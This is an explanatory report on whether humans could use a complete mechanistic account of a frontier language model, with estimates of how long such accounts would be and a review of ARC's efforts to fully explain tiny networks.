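# Whether people could understand a complete mechanistic account of a frontier AI model

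## What would a complete mechanistic account of a model contain?

A mechanistic account of an AI model explains what the model does in terms of its internal parts and how they interact. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that produces these accounts, studies neural networks, especially the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The hardest models to explain are frontier models, the most capable of their time, which now have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Most accounts so far cover a fragment of a model's behaviour. Some researchers hope that AI systems will one day explain everything a model does. Whether people could use such an account, even if it were correct, is still an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what the account would contain.

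### Inside a language model

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that fix what those operations do, and nobody chooses them by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how developers start with random values and give the model a single task, predicting the next word of a text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more likely. Training consists of trillions of these repetitions. Activations are different numbers, which the network's components produce while processing a text and which change with every text.

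Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose anatomy Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, lay out. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something and adds the result back in. After L layers, the vector at any token is therefore a plain sum:

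$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, and aₖ and mₖ are the contributions of the two halves of layer k. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

The first half of a layer, which contributes aₖ, consists of attention heads working in parallel. Each head picks out the tokens that matter to the current one and copies information from them into the current token's vector. The second half, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple function to each (in the classic design, one that turns negative values into zero), and compresses the result back to the vector's original size. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the recall of facts to MLPs.

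Listing what each neuron responds to mostly fails to explain a language model, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for features, which are patterns of activity that represent something, such as the colour red or words of praise. Strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the model's behaviour accordingly. A feature is often a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons.

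A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier in which features for windows, wheels and car bodies feed into a car detector. Language models have circuits too. The article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which the model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal step for Texas combined with another for "say a capital" to give Austin.

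The leading hypothesis for why single neurons mix unrelated things is superposition, which means that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature occurred only rarely, the network stored more than two.

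If the five directions are spaced evenly round a circle, they are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is on at strength 1, its two neighbours falsely read about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, and the two far features read about −0.81. Setting negative values to zero removes the far features' readings, and subtracting a small constant beforehand removes the neighbours'. But if two features that are not neighbours switch on together, the raw reading for each falls to 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. The scheme is therefore useful only when features are rarely active.

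That is a toy model, and Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons. If the hypothesis holds for large language models, an account written in features has more entries than the network has neurons.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

A model's weights, together with the code that runs them, are already a complete description of it. With enough hardware, anyone can use them to compute the model's output for any input, and can read or change every number along the way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist being able to measure and manipulate every atom. For a single input, one can also write out every multiplication and addition between the text and the predicted word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it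 amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. But a reader learns almost nothing from it about why the model answered as it did, or what it would do with a slightly different text.

Describing a model differs from explaining it, even in the smallest case. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which turns a token into a vector and the vector straight into a prediction. Its description is two tables of numbers and the instruction to multiply them. The explanation is that the product approximates how often each token follows another, so that "Barack" raises the odds of "Obama". This tells a reader what each entry in the product means and why training put it there, but someone who wants the odds after "Barack" still has to look them up.

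A complete mechanistic account has to name the model's intermediate variables, give the meaning of each, show how each arises from earlier ones, and explain all of the model's behaviour. Leaving nothing out is not enough, or the weight file would qualify. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality of an explanation into faithfulness, meaning how well it matches the model, and complexity. By these measures, the weight file is perfectly faithful but extremely complex.

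*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, ties every mechanistic explanation to a behaviour and a range of examples, so somebody has to decide whether a complete account covers ordinary conversation or any string of tokens. They also have to decide how much error to allow, because a maximally precise explanation includes a lot of noise, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe. The field has no agreed rule for either choice, and it lacks a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

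Matching the model's outputs is not enough for faithfulness either. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recall a small transformer that learned modular addition, where numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. People would add and carry, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which work with waves. An account that described the network as adding and carrying would predict every answer correctly but be wrong about how the network produced it.

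A complete account of a frontier model would contain at least an inventory of features, with what each means and what triggers it, the circuits that link them, and how the results combine into an output. It would also have to cover whatever doesn't fit a tidy scheme, such as memorised answers, rules of thumb that work most of the time, and exceptions. Some entries might lack names. Barez and colleagues allow for the possibility that a network consistently uses concepts with no natural human description.

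### Taking a network apart

Researchers produce mechanistic accounts of models by reverse engineering them. Sharkey and colleagues divide this process into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions.

Decomposition is hard because the parts an engineer would name (neurons, heads, layers) do not each do a single job. The most popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions, where each entry is ideally a feature. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. A complete account would also have to explain the behaviour lost in that replacement.

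To describe a part, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly, look for what they have in common, and then trace how the part affects later computation. People see patterns in such texts too easily. They find plausible meanings even for directions picked at random, and in one experiment on the language model BERT, annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which set of texts they saw.

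In the third step, researchers therefore treat the description as a hypothesis and try to disprove it, typically by intervening on the network. In the Anthropic experiments, researchers replaced the internal values for "antonym" with those for "synonym". When asked for the opposite of "small", the model then answered "little" instead of "large", as expected if the values had been labelled correctly. A stricter test is to build a replacement for the described part by hand from the explanation and put it in the network. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which this worked for the curve detectors of an image model. If a description fails its test, the researchers revise the description or the decomposition.

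### Four questions in one

People who ask whether anyone will ever fully understand a frontier model tend to conflate four questions: whether a complete account exists, whether anyone can find it, whether anyone can verify it, and whether a person can use it.

A model's weights are a complete account of it in a trivial sense. An account shorter than a list of everything the network does is possible only if its behaviour has structure. A network that had only memorised random data would have none. Frontier models can handle inputs that were not in their training data, which is good evidence of structure, though it does not show that structure accounts for all of their behaviour.

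Finding a complete mechanistic account is a practical problem. Barez and colleagues describe fine-grained analysis of frontier models as expensive and sometimes intractable, and researchers disagree about whether completeness is the right goal. AI systems that do the research could make such an account easier to find without resolving the other questions.

Verification is also difficult because many published explanations describe a stand-in for the model. *Circuit Tracing*, for example, replaces the MLPs with more readable components trained to approximate them, then traces the computation in the resulting stand-in. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how stable the readings from such stand-ins are. They replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the twenty most active features before and after. For one stand-in for GPT-2, the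 overlap (features common to both sets, divided by all features in either) fell to 0.27 in the worst layer. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of these edits. Ladner and Althoff also proved limits on how far a stand-in can depart from the original, but only one layer at a time. Their verifiers do not yet scale to a whole model.

This report is about the fourth question, whether a person can use the account, which would remain open even if the answer to the other three were yes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the existence, discovery and understanding of an explanation, but they expect understanding to follow fairly easily from discovery. They conjecture, without arguing for it, that a human with enough time and memory should be able to understand a good explanation of a network, however it was found. The conjecture depends mostly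 on having enough time and memory. People have a limited amount of both, and an explanation that would take a thousand years to absorb is useless to them even if they could understand each line.

### Three ways of using the account

Sharkey and colleagues' working definition of understanding a network is the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it. Philosophers have stricter and looser definitions. Even under this practical one, a person could relate to a complete mechanistic account in three quite different ways.

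People could hold the whole account in mind, as a programmer can with a fifty-line program. They could then see how a change in one part would affect another, and notice problems nobody had asked about.

People could look up any part as needed, as engineers do with software too large for any of them to know. This works only if the account divides into parts that make sense separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call this property decomposability, and value it because it lets people reason about a model "without fitting the whole thing in our heads". It is uncertain how decomposable real networks are. A feature's position relative to the others seems to carry meaning, and if explaining what one feature does requires the relations among all of them, people who read its entry alone will be misled. Quanta Magazine also notes that when researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts sometimes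 take over its function. People wouldn't be able to tell this from the entry for the missing part. It would also be hard to know which entry to consult.

People could instead rely on a team of specialists who have read the account, a program that processes it, or an AI interpreter, meaning an AI system that examines another model's internals and answers people's questions about it. They would then need to know very little of the account's content, and would mostly have a reason to trust whoever or whatever had read it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a similar case, in which an investor whose AI recommends a stock can either go by the AI's track record or ask for reasons about the business. They compare a prediction without reasons to a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why.

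In practice, relying on a reader overlaps with looking things up. If a regulator asks an AI interpreter whether a model has a hidden goal and receives only a "no", the regulator is relying on the interpreter. If the interpreter also provides the relevant circuit and a test that the regulator's own staff can run, the regulator is looking up part of the account, though the interpreter chose which part.

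## How long would a complete account of a frontier model be?

Nobody has written a complete account of a frontier model, and researchers have no agreed way of estimating how long one would be. They could count the information in the parameters, the model's parts, or the arithmetic it performs. Depending on which they count, reading the account would take from a few years to many times the age of the universe.

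*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary critical of the field, estimates that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory takes up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph.

### What the parameters can store

One way to estimate the length is to measure how many bits of information a network contains, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* for small transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They trained each one on random sequences of 64 tokens, with every token drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048), and each sequence carries 704. Random data contains no patterns to learn, so a network can predict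 it better than chance only by memorising it.

After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write down the data with the help of the network's predictions. They subtracted this from the data's full size to find how much the network had stored. This amount rose as they added data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

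An earlier experiment produced a lower figure. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks on invented biographies of up to 20 million people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They used each network's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, but fell to 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

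Applying these figures to a real model requires a published parameter count, which the leading American companies do not provide for their best models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, does publish counts, and *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026) lists a version of its model Kimi K2 at one trillion parameters. Only 32 billion of them work on any one token, because Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. For storage, however, the total is what counts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts had only 1.3 times less capacity than an ordinary one, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time. At 3.6 bits each, Kimi K2's parameters could hold

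$$10^{12} \times 3.6 \text{ bits} = 3.6 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits} = 450 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

If each word of the account carries 10 bits, as if the writer chose it from 1,024 equally likely words, the account would be 360 billion words long, 80 times as many as English Wikipedia had in early 2024. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take about 2,700 years without a break, or 8,200 years at eight hours a day.

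The result depends heavily on the number of bits per parameter, and that number varies with what the network has to memorise. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits for networks that memorised random labels. At the other extreme, a parameter stored in 16 bits cannot hold more than 16 bits of anything. For a model with a trillion parameters, the estimates are:

| Bits per parameter | Basis | Size | Reading time without a break |
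|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | Random labels | 98 GB | 600 years |
| 2 | Invented biographies | 250 GB | 1,500 years |
| 3.6 | Random sequences | 450 GB | 2,700 years |
| 16 | Every bit of a 16-bit weight file | 2,000 GB | 12,200 years |

Some researchers think the experimental figures are too low. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, attribute this to short training and limited tuning in the earlier work. They looked for the smallest one-layer network that could memorise a given set of random facts, and found that the length of its vectors had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But their largest set had 49,920 facts. They also counted separately the table that turns tokens into vectors, which grew with the data, so the result does not show that the whole network stores facts so efficiently.

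Kimi K2 is 50,000 times larger than the largest network in Morris and colleagues' capacity experiment, so applying their figure to it is a long extrapolation. The extrapolation also assumes that K2 is filled to capacity. When the same researchers trained networks on real text, the networks memorised passages until they ran out of room, then began to replace them with general patterns. Frontier models are trained on far more text than they could store word for word, so they presumably contain many such patterns. The experiments on random data can't be used to work out how many bits these patterns take up.

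Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound on capacity, since training may not find the best way to store the data. A particular model can hold no more than its capacity, and may hold less. The 450 gigabytes are therefore a reasonable guess at the most that Kimi K2 holds, but not an estimate of the least. If the parameters did hold 450 gigabytes of patternless data, no shorter account would let a reader recover all of it.

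Ten bits per word is also very dense for an explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks total 20.5 billion words and contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is under 0.7 bits per word. At that density, writing out Kimi K2's contents would take almost 3 trillion words, even using the lower figure of 2 bits per parameter, and reading them would take at least 22,000 years.

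Newer models are larger. Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, which raises the figure from 2,700 years to 7,700. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the largest open model in the world in November 2026, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the sizes of closed models from their accuracy on questions about obscure facts. Several of the estimates exceed the size of the largest open model at the time, but they could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

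### A catalogue of parts

Much of what a model stores may be of no interest to someone who wants to know how it works. A list of the model's features would be closer to a mechanistic account, and much shorter. In 2024 Anthropic fitted a dictionary of 34 million entries to a single layer in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. If each entry were described in about ten words, such as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in any language", the catalogue would have about 340 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person could read it in just under eight years of eight-hour days.

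This is a lower bound, because the dictionary was incomplete even for its one layer. The model could name every London borough, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Later dictionaries have not obviously closed the gap. One from 2025 had 30 million entries, but it had to cover every layer of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

It is hard to say how many features are missing. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the usual scores make these dictionaries look better than they are. The scores compare the damage from using a dictionary with the damage from erasing the model's activations altogether. Erasing them is so damaging that a score above 90% is easy to reach. On this scale, a dictionary that captured only a tenth of the features might still make predictions just slightly worse. The best result Bushnaq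 knew of was the GPT-4 dictionary mentioned earlier, with its tenfold loss. Using dictionaries in several layers at once, as studying circuits requires, could do more damage.

A list of features also leaves out how they affect one another. Among 34 million features there are

$$\frac{34{,}000{,}000 \times 33{,}999{,}999}{2} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{14}$$

possible pairs. At ten words a pair, reading about them would take 44 million years. Groups of three would add another 6.6 × 10²¹ entries.

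The features in most of these pairs are probably unrelated, so the number of possible pairs is only an upper limit on the number of entries about pairs. If each feature had a hundred partners that mattered (a figure chosen only for illustration), there would be 1.7 billion pairs to describe, and the descriptions would take about 130 years to read. But someone would have to establish that the other pairs don't matter before leaving them out.

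That can take a lot of computation. In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Jason Gross, who works on interpretability and software verification, gave the example of random directions in a space with many dimensions. Almost all pairs of these directions are nearly at right angles, so they hardly interfere with one another. But finding out how close to right angles a particular set is generally requires comparing the directions two at a time. A computer can do this, and the account could then give the result in one line: no other pair interferes by more than a stated amount. This would save the reader the 44 million years, but the reader would have to trust the computer's check.

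### Writing out the computation

Bushnaq considers the discussion of length premature. A 17th-century scholar trying to understand how a Toyota Corolla moves would need to learn about combustion engines before studying a blueprint of every plate and cable. Bushnaq likewise wants to know the basic principles that allow GPT-4 to talk, ideally as a sketch of code that a person could write without training a network.

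In *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies*, Gross objects to using the length of the weights, because they describe the model without establishing what it does. Gross argues that the proper brute-force length is that of "the program trace of running the network on every datapoint in pretrain", meaning every arithmetic step the finished model would take on all the text in its main training data. This trace does establish what the model does, and an explanation is good to the extent that it establishes the same thing with less work.

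*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) treats an explanation of a network as a proof about its behaviour. Running the model on every example proves exactly how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of the model. If the model is always right, running it on half of the examples proves that its accuracy is at least 50%. An explanation contains some understanding if it proves a higher minimum accuracy than running examples would with the same amount of computation.

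The trace is easy to estimate for A.X K2, a model developed for a South Korean government programme. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token. Suppose that the training data comes to 8.5 trillion tokens. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a single run through the data takes about

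$$2 \times (3.3 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.6 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. This leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in the attention heads, which depends on the length of each text. If every result took up two bytes, the trace would fill about a trillion terabytes. A person who read one operation in the time it takes to read a word would need 4 × 10¹⁵ years, or some 300,000 times the age of the universe. For the largest models the trace is longer still: *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts Kimi K3's active parameters at 104 billion, so each token takes about three times as many operations as in A.X K2.

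The trace is an upper limit on the work needed to establish what the model does on this set of texts. The limit would be far higher for an account that covered every possible text. Gross told Filan about a tiny transformer that picks the largest of four numbers. Checking it on every possible input takes a minute or a minute and a half, but the same check for twenty numbers would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. Each extra token multiplies the number of inputs by the size of the vocabulary. A.X K2 has a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens, which allows about 10⁵² different ten-token texts.

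Gross's length measures work. The trace itself can be described in relatively few bits, because anyone with the weights, the training data and a short program could regenerate it. For A.X K2, these total about 20 terabytes, with 1.4 for the weights at 16 bits per parameter and 18 for the assumed 8.5 trillion tokens of text, if each token is stored as a plain number. An explanation reported to have "compressed" a model may therefore have saved storage, computation or both.

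It also means that an explanation could be excellent by Gross's standard and still be too long for anyone to read. At 3.6 bits per parameter, A.X K2 could store about 310 gigabytes. An account of that size would be more than three trillion times smaller than the written-out trace, but would take 1,900 years to read.

### Facts that need only an index

A reader may be able to skip most of those 1,900 years. Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that provide skills such as reasoning and following instructions, and those that handle language. This division is theoretical, and Li does not measure how many parameters are in each group. The first group behaves differently from the other two. For instance, a model can't work out the year in which a university was founded, so it needs around 9 bits to store which of about 500 plausible years is correct.

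Li tested this by asking open models 1,400 questions, most of them about obscure facts. An earlier study had estimated that the model size needed for a given level of capability halves about every three and a half months. If this applied to facts, newer models should know far more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models, Li found no clear improvement with release date. For mixture-of-experts models, total size also predicted knowledge better than active size did. Developers have apparently learned to fit skills, but not facts, into fewer parameters.

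An account could therefore explain once how the model looks up a founding year and list the years themselves in a table. People would consult the table when they needed a fact, and would only have to read about the mechanisms. If facts made up 90% of the 450 gigabytes in Kimi K2, the rest would take about 270 years to read. If they made up 99%, it would take about 27 years, which one person could just about manage. Nobody knows the true share, or whether the mechanisms themselves can be described more briefly.

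There are two reasons to be cautious about this saving. Someone who reads only the index will miss any odd entries in the table, and AI Frontiers argues that risks often arise from such edge cases. Mechanisms may also take more space to write out than they occupy in the network. In the discussion under Bushnaq's post, one participant guessed that translating a TinyStories model, a very small network trained on simple children's stories, into readable code would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes of "spaghetti". One such model has 21 million parameters, which at 3.6 bits each could hold less than 10 megabytes. The participant's figure is only a guess, but readable code would plausibly be longer because it has to spell out conditions and connections that a network packs into overlapping numbers.

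The reading times above assume a pace suited to ordinary prose, and the estimates don't measure how difficult the account would be or how much of it a person would need to have in mind at once. In answer to the Corolla example, Gross says that a scholar who knew about sparks and burning petrol could follow a frame-by-frame description of the car, and that the remaining problem would be "fitting the explanation into their head all at once". Dividing up the reading does not solve that problem. Ten thousand people reading eight hours a day could get through all 360 billion words about Kimi K2 in ten months, but each would have read only one ten-thousandth of the account.

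## Which networks have been completely explained so far?

Researchers have so far completely explained only very small networks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and invited other researchers to explain them. ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands networks in the collection with up to 32 parameters (*AlgZoo*, 2026). Kimi K2 has about 30 billion times as many. Other researchers have tried to fully explain small networks, including the one that learned modular addition, but ARC doubts that the field is close to explaining the AlgZoo models by ARC's demanding standard.

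### How ARC tests for completeness

For ARC, explaining a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which is a figure, such as its accuracy, that someone deduces from the network's structure. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on, say, a thousand inputs, counting the correct answers, and assuming that it does about as well on the rest. Sampling gives a good figure but doesn't explain why the network performs that well. Mechanistic estimates can be poor. For example, someone who knows only that a network chooses between ten options can estimate its accuracy at 10%.

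One way to judge a mechanistic estimate is to ask whether it comes as close to the truth as sampling does for the same amount of computation. To judge whether an explanation is complete, ARC uses a stricter test called surprise accounting, which measures how much luck remains in the story once the explanation is in hand. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) gives the formula:

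$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first term measures the coincidences in the explanation, which are facts about the network that hold for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still looks given the explanation. Both are in bits, so a coincidence with a probability of one half adds one bit, and one with a probability of one in 1,024 adds ten.

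ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs TRUE. Without any explanation, the output for each of the 256 possible input combinations could be TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Noting this takes one bit and reduces the total, including that bit, to about 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. Checking this takes 15 bits for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pattern of ANDs and ORs. Since "something or its opposite" is always true, no surprise remains, and the total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

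A person could keep looking for an explanation with lower total surprise, so the test needs a stopping point. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks applies ten bits of optimisation, and training applies far more. An explanation whose total surprise is far above this limit has probably missed some structure.

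### A network with ten parameters

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a few internal neurons after each:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; A\,h + b\,x)$$

Here x is the number just read, h is the list of neuron values before reading it, A and b are tables of weights, and the maximum turns negative values into zero. A third table holds the remaining weights and converts the final neuron values into a score for each position. The smallest of these networks has two neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest number is the smaller one. It has 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries.

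It is easiest to start from a version that ARC built by hand, in which every weight is +1 or −1. After reading x₀ and x₁, its two neurons hold

$$\max(0,\; x_1 - x_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\; x_0 - x_1).$$

If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. When the first neuron is active, the second number is larger, so the network picks the first number. Anyone who follows the two formulas can see that the network never fails.

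The trained network has the same general design with untidier weights, and the explanation has to show that the untidiness does little harm. Suppose that x₀ runs along the horizontal axis of a graph and x₁ up the vertical. Each neuron is either on or off at each step, and these switches divide the graph into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the difference between the network's two scores is a simple formula:

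$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$$

The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive and change from wedge to wedge. The network is right if Δ is negative above the diagonal x₀ = x₁ and positive below it.

Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the diagonal, and in these, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to determine the sign of Δ. In one of them, for example, both numbers are positive and x₁ is larger than x₀. The analysis shows that a₁ is also larger than a₀, so a₁x₁ exceeds a₀x₀ and Δ is negative, as it should be.

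The diagonal runs through the other two wedges, where the network switches its answer along a line that coincides with the diagonal only if a₀ and a₁ are equal. ARC found that they match to about one part in 2,048, so the network gives the wrong answer in two thin slivers between its own line and the diagonal. Together the slivers span about 1/2,048 of a radian, or one part in 13,000 of the full circle. This agrees with the error rate that ARC measured by running the network. The calculation took only a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

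The explanation's surprise comes from the checks along the way. ARC checked the signs of all ten parameters and whether each of four weights was larger or smaller than 1, for 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in the four outer wedges cost one bit each. The near-equality in the other two cost 11 bits each, because a match to one part in 2¹¹ is that unlikely by chance. The total is

$$14 + 4 + 22 = 40 \text{ bits},$$

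with almost no surprise left over, since the calculation was essentially exact.

ARC did not measure how much optimisation went into the network, which determines whether 40 bits is few enough. It argues that 40 "plausibly matches" that amount, because making the coefficients in the two middle wedges almost equal probably took some optimisation. The only firm limit is the size of the weights, which would be 320 bits at 32 bits per parameter. Even for a network with ten parameters, then, judging the explanation complete is partly subjective.

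### Thirty-two parameters, then 432

ARC's next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, checking every region would have been too crude, so ARC looked for approximate symmetries that allow one check to cover several regions. The resulting estimates of the network's accuracy were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC also used what it had learned to build a version with 99.99% accuracy. It thinks it more or less fully understands the trained network, but is less sure than with the smaller one. The analysis of that ten-parameter network fits on a page or two, whereas this one fills separate sets of notes.

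Checking region by region fails for larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Each neuron switches on or off again for every number the network reads, and each round of switching can split the existing regions. A network with 16 neurons that reads ten numbers has 160 such switches, which allow up to 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, combinations, although most of them can never occur. An explanation that uses at least one bit per region soon takes up more bits than the weights. It then cannot pass ARC's test, because the weights are an upper limit on the optimisation that training can have applied.

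ARC has put substantial effort into a network of exactly this size, with 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%, and has not managed to explain it fully. It did work out what five of the 16 neurons do:

| Neuron | What it holds, approximately | After reading 3, 8, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 8 |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds that | 0 |
| 7 | How far the latest number falls short of the largest so far | 3 |
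| 6 | The same, ignoring the second-to-last number | 0 |
| 1 | The same, ignoring the third-to-last number | 3 |

The last three neurons are useful in combination. In the example, neuron 7 shows that some number is larger than the 5. Neuron 6 excludes the 8 and shows that no other number is larger, so the 5 is the second-largest. ARC extended this idea to every position to build, by hand, a network that is right 99% of the time.

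But the hand-built network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, so the trained one can't be a direct copy of it. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of its own version. ARC had found a good method for the task and a partial account of the method the trained network uses.

The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate. ARC obtained them by treating weights close to 0, +1 or −1 as exactly those values. The formula for neuron 1 builds on those for the other four and inherits their errors, and the network repeats the calculation with each number it reads. ARC notes that the error becomes more significant for more complex neurons. The network gets 4.7% of lists wrong, and some of those failures presumably come from the small deviations that the formulas leave out, so a person who knew only the formulas could not work out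 how often the network fails.

Several readers of ARC's announcement took up the challenge. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that their inputs closely followed a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest had appeared. The formula accounted for about 99% of the variation, though less for some subsets of the data. It did not show how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which is the required output.

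Another reader, Martin Keane, found that the network's accuracy rose to 100% when he set every number except the largest two to zero, so its mistakes come from the other numbers, which should not affect the answer. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy. Keane also found that the network seems to encode its answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. For any given positions of these two numbers, the pattern of active neurons is fairly consistent, and the remaining steps reduce to a single linear calculation. But each ordered pair of positions has its own calculation, and a list of ten numbers has 90 such pairs.

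ARC replied by asking whether this could become a mechanistic estimate, which would mean deducing the regularities from the weights instead of observing them while the network runs. No one appears to have published a solution since, with or without AI. ARC's best results of 2026 concern networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method that predicts the average output of such networks more efficiently than sampling, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation, but it relies on the weights being random and does not yet work for trained networks. An ARC researcher wrote in a later overview that, for problems that involve finding the structure in a computation and using it in an estimate, the group does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

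AI assistance could change that quickly. ARC's researchers already rely heavily on it, according to *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post by ARC's executive director, and a 432-parameter network is a small, well-defined target for an AI system.

### Single behaviours in language models

Researchers have explained parts of much larger networks. A well-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, that Wang and colleagues described in 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from that name, and others copy the remaining name. This account treats each attention head, which has nearly 200,000 weights, as a single part. It explains what the heads do in this kind of sentence, but not what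 they do in other text.

OpenAI has since tried to explain networks down to the level of single weights by training ones that are easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every table to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, so a model had less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

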